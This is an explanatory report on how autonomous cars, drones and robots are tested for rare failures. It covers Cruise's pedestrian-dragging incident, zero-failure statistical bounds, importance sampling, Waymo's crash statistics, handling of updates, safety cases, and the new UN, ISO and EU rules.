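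To test this, engineers can put a car with a low battery in simulated gridlock and check whether it parks while it still has enough charge. They should then repeat the test with the nearest depot closed, because a power cut can reduce the number of working chargers just when many cars need them. During the December outage, Waymo's facilities lost power, so it began calling cars back at about 3 p.m.

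### When pulling over is the danger

Most of the cars in these cases stayed still when they should have moved. The opposite happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

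In its recall report to NHTSA the following month, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. After such a collision, the car was programmed to clear the lane if it could. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped in a similar case.

The fallback worked as designed, but for a different kind of accident from the one that had happened. The car could still steer and brake, so it would have passed a test of the pull-over alone. To expose the fault, testers would have had to stage a collision, make the car misjudge the direction of impact, and leave a soft dummy under the car. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would have been unlikely to reveal the fault.

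After hitting a person, a car should stay where it is unless it can confirm that nobody is underneath or in its way. Its roof sensors can't see under the body, though anyone standing beside the car would easily have seen where the woman was. Remote staff could check through cameras low on the car, but only if someone answers.

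## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate, and what does an update change?

A fault that causes harm only once in 10 million miles or more, like Cruise's, can go undetected through years of test driving. A clean test record can therefore put an upper limit on how often a device is likely to fail, but it can't show that the device has no faults.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is

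P = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, engineers set P to 0.05 and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

This is the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would end without a failure. A robot that has worked for 3,000 hours without failing may therefore still fail once every 1,000 hours on average. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342 years with a thousand devices running continuously.

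*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and one ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

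More frequent events need far fewer miles. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formulas to their three human benchmarks:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to estimate that rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

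The figures in the last column are much larger because an estimate that precise needs about 96 events, from (1.96/0.2)².

### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the failure rate is constant, the test conditions represent real use and the system stays the same. Wear can raise the failure rate, so an old device may fail more often than the new ones tested. A software update changes the system, so a test with an update halfway through is two shorter tests of different systems.

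Test conditions that match actual use are the hardest to arrange. Suppose a drone fails once per 1,000 hours in fog and never in clear air. After 30,000 failure-free hours in fog-free Phoenix, the upper bound on its failure rate is one per 10,000 hours. In a city with fog 20% of the time, the same drone fails once per 5,000 hours, twice as often as the bound allows. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warned that nobody knew how to use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

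The benchmark also has to cover the same kind of vehicle as the one being tested. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and increase the number of test miles needed to show that a self-driving car meets it.

### The limit for very reliable systems

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before robotaxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours on average, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

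Requiring no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system failing at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli examined published data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug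 takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In their example, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer.

Cloud computing has weakened the objection that this much testing takes too long. A million copies of a simulator running in real time would accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months. But every copy would have the same errors, and confirming that the simulator is accurate to one failure in a billion hours would require the real-world evidence that the simulation was meant to replace.

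### Four ways to need less testing

**Prior evidence.** In a Bayesian calculation, engineers use design reviews or experience with similar products to assign a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then update those probabilities with the results. Suppose they are 90% sure that a controller fails once per billion hours, and give a 10% probability to a hidden flaw that makes it fail once per 100,000 hours. After about 700,000 hours without a failure, far fewer than the three billion that testing alone requires, the possible flaw adds only about one expected failure per billion hours.

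The saving depends on assuming that no intermediate rate is possible. If the flaw might instead cause one failure per 100 million hours, 700,000 failure-free hours would hardly change the probability that the flaw exists. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider expert judgement probably unavoidable in such claims and look for ways to keep the claims conservative. Conservatism is especially important for a new learned model, because experience with older products may not apply to it.

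Testing can measure the rate of injuries and minor crashes much sooner than the rate of deaths, as the table above shows. But these rates are evidence about deaths only if the ratio between mild and severe events is known. Human traffic has about one death per 71 reported injuries. If a robotaxi causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, but each injury is five times as likely to be fatal, it saves no lives. A car that avoids ordinary bumps but sometimes drags a pedestrian could have such a ratio.

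**Separate testing of components.** If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and fail independently, both miss the same one once in 100 million encounters. Testers can check each detector with about 30,000 encounters, provided that neither misses anyone, whereas confirming the joint figure directly would take 300 million. Separate testing is enough only if the failures are independent, but models often make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates.

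*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains an alternative for complex systems that have a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. Engineers multiply the probability that the complex system fails by the probability that the backup is imperfect. The hard part is justifying the second probability. A simple emergency brake, for example, is imperfect if mud can block its only sensor.

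**Rare-event simulation.** Testers can deliberately simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This technique is called importance sampling. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a version in three steps. A statistical model first learns where safe situations turn into unsafe ones. The testers then sample mostly from the risky region, while keeping some ordinary situations in the mix. Finally, they weight each result by

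w = probability in normal use/probability in the test

and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. DNV, an assurance company, reports that the method gave tighter limits than ordinary random sampling in simulations of a car's cruise control and a four-propeller drone.

### A worked example of importance sampling

Suppose one car follows another in a simulation, and in one drive out of 10,000 the leader brakes hard while the gap is short. The car behind crashes in 10% of those drives and never in any others, so its true crash probability is one in 100,000 per drive.

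With 10,000 ordinary runs, testers would expect 0.1 crashes and would probably see none. Instead, they take half the runs from the risky situation and half from normal driving. The 5,000 risky runs produce about 500 crashes. A risky drive has a probability of 0.0001 in normal use and about 0.5 in this test, so each crash has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is

(500 × 0.0002)/10,000 = 0.00001

which is the true value of one in 100,000. Its 95% margin of error is about 8%, and ordinary sampling would need about 56 million runs for the same precision.

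This estimate covers only the risky situation the testers knew about. Suppose the car also crashes in one of 100,000 other drives, for example because of low sun. The 5,000 ordinary runs would probably miss that, and the estimate would be half the true rate. With 5,000 clean runs, the zero-failure bound limits the crash rate in other situations only to about 3 in 5,000, which is 60 times the estimate. The frequency of the risky situation matters as much. If cars ahead brake hard at short distances five times as often on real roads as the estimate assumes, the true crash rate is also five times higher. DNV's guarantee similarly holds only if the simulator is realistic and the distribution of operating conditions is right.

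### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
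|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. A count this small could be low by chance, but even nine crashes, roughly the top of the 95% interval, would be about 85% fewer than predicted.

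Waymo produced this comparison itself and has an interest in the result. But the crash counts come from reports it has to file with the US road-safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies don't. Nobody can therefore calculate how often the other companies' cars crash per mile.

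The most debatable adjustment is for injury crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. The smaller advantage still supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets.

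The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human traffic would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's total is just short of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It pools many software and hardware versions, although recent ones account for most of the miles. Waymo says it pools them for statistical power, but its total rose by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If one version drove 50 million miles without a serious-injury crash, its upper limit would be 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. A separate figure for each major version now seems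 feasible for serious injuries, but for deaths it would take more than a year of driving without an update.

A good average can also hide a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Waymo recalled its cars because of a fault involving flooded roads when its published record already covered 170 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The fault affected both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system.

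Comparing crashes by type can also reveal problems. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, only 48% fewer than the 169 predicted, and these made up nearly half of their injury crashes. The count includes cases where another driver hit a stopped Waymo, so it would be worth checking how many followed an unnecessary stop.

### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that an update contains a flaw that would kill one person per million miles. That possibility adds one expected death per 100 million miles, which is nearly the death rate for human drivers. Miles driven before the update can't lower this estimate, because the flaw didn't exist then. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so evidence from before the fix counts only if engineers have good reason to believe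 that the fix added no new fault.

Change-impact analysis is the search for such reasons. Engineers list everything the change could affect and decide which earlier results still apply:

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Heat, vibration and water tests of the housing | Accuracy, bad weather, device against reference, timing and braking |
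| New lidar settings | Tests of the camera and brakes | Rain and dust, false readings, and every function that uses the distances |
| New compiler for the same model | Tests of the sensors | Device against reference, and timing |
| New logging program | Accuracy of the model on its own | Timing with all programs running |
| Same camera model, new unit | Most tests of the design | Calibration, focus and image quality |
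| Different camera model | Tests of the brakes and planner with correct object lists | Nearly all sensing tests, and the degradation alarm |

The Pendleton update belongs in the second row because it changed the drones' altitude sensing, but the crashes came from the landing logic. The effects of retraining are harder to contain. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions use a changed line of code, but retraining can change every weight in a model, so teaching a detector to recognise people lying down might make it worse at recognising cyclists.

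Regression tests look for such side effects by running the old and new versions on the same situations. The set should include every past failure, and testers should count newly broken cases separately from newly fixed ones. If the new version causes no new failures in 10,000 randomly chosen situations, it may still cause them in up to 0.03% of situations overall. A car that meets 20 situations an hour could then have a new failure about once a week in continuous driving. Developers who keep tuning a model against the same set can also make it pass without improving it elsewhere, so they need to reserve some situations for the final check.

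### Staged release

In a staged release, a maker gives an update to a few devices first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Waymo does something similar with new cars and cities. In July 2026, it was driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It also planned to offer driverless rides in four new cities, first to employees and then to the public.

Releasing an update to a small part of a fleet first limits the harm if the update is bad, but also makes the problem harder to detect. Waymo has reported driving over four million miles a week. Suppose it gave 1% of its fleet an update that made injury crashes ten times as frequent. Those cars would drive about 40,000 miles in a week and have less than a one-in-four chance of an injury crash. If 10% of the fleet got the update, the chance would rise to 93%, but even with a harmless update, that many cars would have nearly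 a one-in-four chance of an injury crash that week.

A maker can get an earlier warning from more frequent events, such as hard braking, late plans and requests for remote help. It should decide in advance what limits would stop the release, and keep the old version ready to reinstall. A dry week provides no evidence about rain, so the maker shouldn't begin the next stage just because a set amount of time has passed.

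### Replaced and ageing parts

A replacement sensor can invalidate earlier evidence even if it has the same part number. For example, a mechanic may fit a new camera slightly out of alignment. After the repair, the workshop should recalibrate the camera and then check it against targets in known positions that weren't used for the calibration. A new windscreen needs the same check because the camera looks through it.

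A device changes as it ages, even if nobody repairs it. If 1,000 robots each run for 3,000 hours without a failure, they total three million hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one per million hours. But no robot has run for more than 3,000 hours, so the test gives no evidence about parts that wear out later. Accelerated life tests can provide some of that evidence when engineers understand the ageing process. A maker can also run a few robots much harder than the rest, so that their parts wear out first, and bring old sensors back to the laboratory to repeat the original tests.

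For the remaining devices, the maker can monitor detection distance, calibration, processing time and false alarms, and compare each device with its own past and with the rest of the fleet. Comparison with the fleet alone can miss a decline that affects every device as the fleet ages. If cameras lose 2% of their detection distance each year, then after about seven years a camera that started at 50 m falls below the 43.3 m stopping distance of the car in the first section, perhaps without reporting a fault.

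In July 2026, Chin and colleagues proposed that devices track this decline themselves and adapt to it. Their framework, Aging-Aware Autonomous Intelligence, gives the power supply, sensors, memory and processor each a health score from 1 (healthy) to 0 (failed). As the scores fall, the device switches to smaller models, plans less far ahead and drops less important tasks. Near the end of its life, it keeps only its essential functions.

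The proposal is still untested on real hardware. The paper is a conceptual comment that mentions simulations of a marine vehicle but doesn't describe their set-up or report any measurements. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of wear models varies with conditions, and that a device might make choices its designers never authorised. They want explicit rules for each change of mode, with human oversight where possible.

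The framework would also make testing harder. A device with three models and three planning ranges has nine configurations, and each needs its own evidence for accuracy and timing. Chin and colleagues prefer continuous adjustment to fixed modes, which would create far more configurations than anyone could test separately. A few fixed modes would use the remaining hardware less efficiently, but a maker could test each one before release.

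## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for?

A maker that has run all these tests still has to convince a regulator that the results show the device is safe, usually by presenting a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to new UN rules on self-driving cars, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence.

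### A safety case for fog

Suppose a maker claims that its car stops for pedestrians in daytime fog. Nobody can test this claim until the maker specifies a speed and a fog density. The maker therefore specifies that the car drives at up to 14 m/s (50 km/h) if visibility is at least 100 m, and parks if visibility is lower. At 14 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 7 + 24.5 = 31.5 m to stop.

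Four smaller claims support the main one. The tests and results here are illustrative:

| Supporting claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At 100 m visibility, the car detects a pedestrian at least 35 m away | Fog-1: dummies in natural fog beside a visibility meter, with the car's own camera and computer | Detected in time on 300 of 300 approaches |
| It starts braking within 0.5 s | Time-1: hot computer, low voltage, all software running | Slowest response 0.47 s |
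| It brakes at 4 m/s² or more on a wet road | Brake-1: track test with worn tyres | Lowest value 4.3 m/s² |
| It recognises when visibility falls below 100 m, and parks | Alarm-1: drives into thickening fog | No result yet |

The first three results show that the car can stop in 100 m visibility with a few metres to spare. But without Alarm-1, nobody knows whether the car would still be driving at 50 km/h in thicker fog. If visibility dropped to 50 m and the car detected a pedestrian only 22 m away, it would hit the person at about 31 km/h. The claim about daytime fog therefore fails despite the other three results.

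The maker can run the missing test or remove fog from the declared operating conditions. It could also have staff call the cars in when weather stations report thick fog, but then it would need evidence that the stations detect local fog and that the cars respond in time.

A reviewer should also question the existing results. Under the zero-failure bound, the miss rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 approaches without a miss. If Fog-1 had used synthetic fog, the case would need another row showing that results in synthetic fog predict results in real fog. The maker has to repeat Fog-1 if it retrains the detector.

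### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists their main parts. The rules have two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to two vehicle agreements.

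These rules require a maker to have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the cars leave service. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. The maker also needs a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its declared operating conditions, including weather and light.

The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and road tests. The maker has to show that its simulations are credible. An amendment of June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, also requires the maker to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. Authorities can run their own tests, and draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) allows these inside, at the edge of or outside the operating conditions. An assessor could drive the car in the example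 into thicker fog and find out what Alarm-1 should have shown.

The maker has to describe how the system falls back after a failure, for example by using redundant parts or switching functions off. The rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". The draft guidance encourages makers to justify which fallback situations they tested and how many. Its drafters removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes, so the guidance doesn't settle whether the 960 runs in the robotaxi campaign described earlier would be enough.

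After the cars go on sale, the maker has to monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report these to the authorities. The cars also have to record data, including images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it.

Crash reports arrive only after someone may have been hurt, so the European Commission has studied earlier warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the Commission's test, which used data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is useful for spotting cars that follow too closely, but it would not reveal a robotaxi waiting in a junction for a reply.

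### When the rules take effect, and for whom

United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, reporting that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

Regulation 185 will bind members of the 1958 vehicle agreement, such as EU countries, the United Kingdom and Japan, unless they object or give notice that they won't apply it from that date. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. Members that apply it generally have to accept each other's approvals, but national traffic law still determines where a car may drive without a driver.

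The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which uses Global Technical Regulation 26. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of these countries then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives its reasons. China's delegate reported in January that the country's national rules build on the draft and add detail. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and its comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

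The working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original versions of the adopted rules did not address. This gap matters for robotaxis, because a shortage of remote staff probably contributed to the stalled cars in San Francisco. Three proposals were still pending. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that makers prepare a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The United Kingdom suggested possible requirements for what a car does when expected remote help doesn't come. Japan wants the group to examine systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

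### The dispute over pass or fail tests

The Japanese co-chair of the working group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Carmakers see this as a weakness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but set out its objections in a letter to NHTSA.

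The draft required a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance objects that the draft didn't define that driver or explain how to demonstrate equal performance. It also argues that auditing a company's procedures doesn't guarantee any minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the people involved. It adds that makers can't tell when they have done "sufficient" testing.

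The fog example supports the last objection. One maker might stop after 300 clean approaches, enough to rule out miss rates above 1%, while another might insist on 30,000, enough to rule out rates above 0.01%. Both could write a well-organised safety case. If approval authorities judge these cases differently, a maker could apply to the most lenient authority and use its approval in other countries.

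But fixed tests can also give false reassurance. Suppose a regulator requires a car to stop for the same dummy in the same fog ten times. Ten passes would rule out only miss rates above about 26%, and makers could tune their detectors to that dummy. Fixed tests also cover only the dangers the regulator anticipated. If they omit smoke and flooded roads, a car could pass them all and still drive into either.

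The Alliance wants measurable tests based on specific traffic situations, but it quotes NHTSA as saying that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". Its criticism of the missing thresholds is therefore stronger than its remedy for now. It also considers the simulation rules too detailed because they cover the qualifications of individual staff. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, likewise prefers performance requirements to prescriptive ones.

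A measurable comparison with human drivers would not settle whether automated vehicles are safe enough either. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a like-for-like human baseline is hard to find and that a lower total harm can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars driving the same distance would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would double.

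The drafters can fix some problems without resolving the dispute. A British paper from October 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Another paper listed the lack of a rule on restarting a function after a fault clears. This omission deserves attention because a car that resumes on stale data could be dangerous.

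Regulators can also ask for both fixed tests and a safety case. For fully automated vehicles, the European Union already sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documents in which the maker demonstrates the absence of unreasonable risk. The tests can catch poor systems with little effort, and the safety case covers situations that no short list of tests could include.

### Four standards for road vehicles

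Makers often build their safety cases on voluntary standards. Four are especially relevant to learned models in cars:

| | ISO 26262 (2018) | ISO 21448 (2022) | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Inadequate behaviour without a malfunction | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The safety case for an autonomous product |
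| Sensors | Detect and control sensor faults | Find weather, glare and other conditions that cause unsafe behaviour | Show that training and test data cover the expected inputs | Argue that sensing is adequate, including when degraded |
| Timing | Handle faults within the fault-tolerant time interval; prevent timing interference between programs | Consider slow responses as a possible insufficiency | Check the model on its target hardware, including its resource limits | Argue that the system responds in time |
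| Hardware faults | Analyse them and assess them against numerical targets | Left to ISO 26262 | Mostly left to ISO 26262 | Identify them and argue that the risk is acceptable |
| Fallback | Define a safe state and how to reach it | Reduce risk, for example by restricting the function | Consider monitors and redundant designs | Argue that degraded operation and fallbacks are safe |

Regulators can refer to these standards and customers can demand them in contracts, but none is itself a law. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and later revise, replace or withdraw.

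ISO 26262 is the most numerical of the four, but its targets exclude mistakes a model makes when the hardware is working correctly. For those mistakes, ISO 21448 requires the developer to set an acceptance criterion and a validation target, but gives no figures for either. In the fog example, the criterion might be no more than one missed pedestrian in 10,000 approaches, and the target might be 30,000 approaches without a miss.

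UL 4600 instead gives a long list of topics that the safety case has to cover. The list would prompt the fog car's maker to consider degraded sensors, but a maker can address every topic and still have weak evidence, so the standard also calls for independent assessment.

### Aircraft, robots, medical devices and weapons

Other industries have their own documents, with very different legal force:

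| Field | Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025 | No |
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Published in 2025 | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| Medical devices | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on planned changes to AI | First finalised in December 2024 | The guidance isn't, but an approved change plan is |
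| Defence | US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Edition of January 2023 | Within the department |

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has developed an approach it calls learning assurance. Applicants define the conditions in which a model will work, show that their data cover those conditions, and check that converting the model for the aircraft's computer hasn't harmed its performance. EASA's 2025 proposal is a step towards turning this approach into formal rules. SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The standard's first version covers only models that stop learning before they enter service.

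ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms. For robots designed to touch people without injuring them, it uses force limits from the earlier ISO/TS 15066, such as about 140 N for a hand or finger trapped against a surface. Testers can check the force with a gauge whether or not the robot's camera recognises the hand, so the limit is a useful second layer of protection when a learned detector may fail. The limit doesn't address a two-legged robot falling on someone. Since 2025, ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

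For model updates, the FDA guidance lets a maker submit a plan that describes the intended changes, their risks and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates within it without a new application. The maker proposes the pass marks, but the FDA reviews them before seeing the results of the update. This arrangement would also suit a robotaxi company that retrains its detector every few months.

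The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written to advise the US Air Force, quotes Directive 3000.09 on testing autonomous weapons. The directive requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to evaluate whether the weapons that office oversees have met standards for rigorous testing in "realistic operational conditions", with "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failures are as low as possible. The quoted passage sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence.

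The committee mentions cold weather, dirty sensors and sensor updates as risks, but it focuses on attacks by an adversary, which most civilian safety tests leave out. A military tester therefore has to consider objects that someone has deliberately hidden as well as objects obscured by fog.

### EU dates for AI in products

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if, among other cases, it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. The 2026 Omnibus amended the Act to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

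The Act requires EU lawmakers to take most of these duties into account when they write new rules for cars and aircraft, but it doesn't apply the duties directly to those vehicles.

Robot makers have an earlier deadline, because the Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot that keeps learning in a factory clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether a model that the maker trains once and then freezes does. For self-evolving systems, the regulation also requires safety-related decisions to be recorded and the recordings kept for a year.

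### Which thresholds have numbers

A maker looking for pass marks for the fog car would find figures for only some of its questions:

| Question | Figure in the rules or standards |
|---|---|
| How often may hardware fail dangerously? | ISO 26262 sets a target of less than 10 FIT at its most demanding level |
| How hard may the car brake during a fallback? | The UN rules include a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² |
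| Which images must it save after an event? | The UN rules specify 7 seconds before and after |
| How many deaths per hour are acceptable? | EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests one per 10 million hours as an indication |
| From how far away must it detect a pedestrian in fog? | None; the maker derives it from the speed and brakes |
| How quickly must it respond? | No general limit for learned models |
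| How often may it miss a pedestrian or fail to recognise thick fog? | None |

It is difficult to show by driving alone that cars meet the EU's suggested maximum death rate. By the zero-failure bound, it would take about 30 million hours without a death, or nearly three and a half years with 1,000 cars running continuously. The regulation allows manufacturers to use other measures if they can justify them.

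The maker has to choose its own limits for missed pedestrians and the fog alarm. It should write them into the safety case before running Fog-1 and Alarm-1, because once it has the results it can always choose limits that its car has met.
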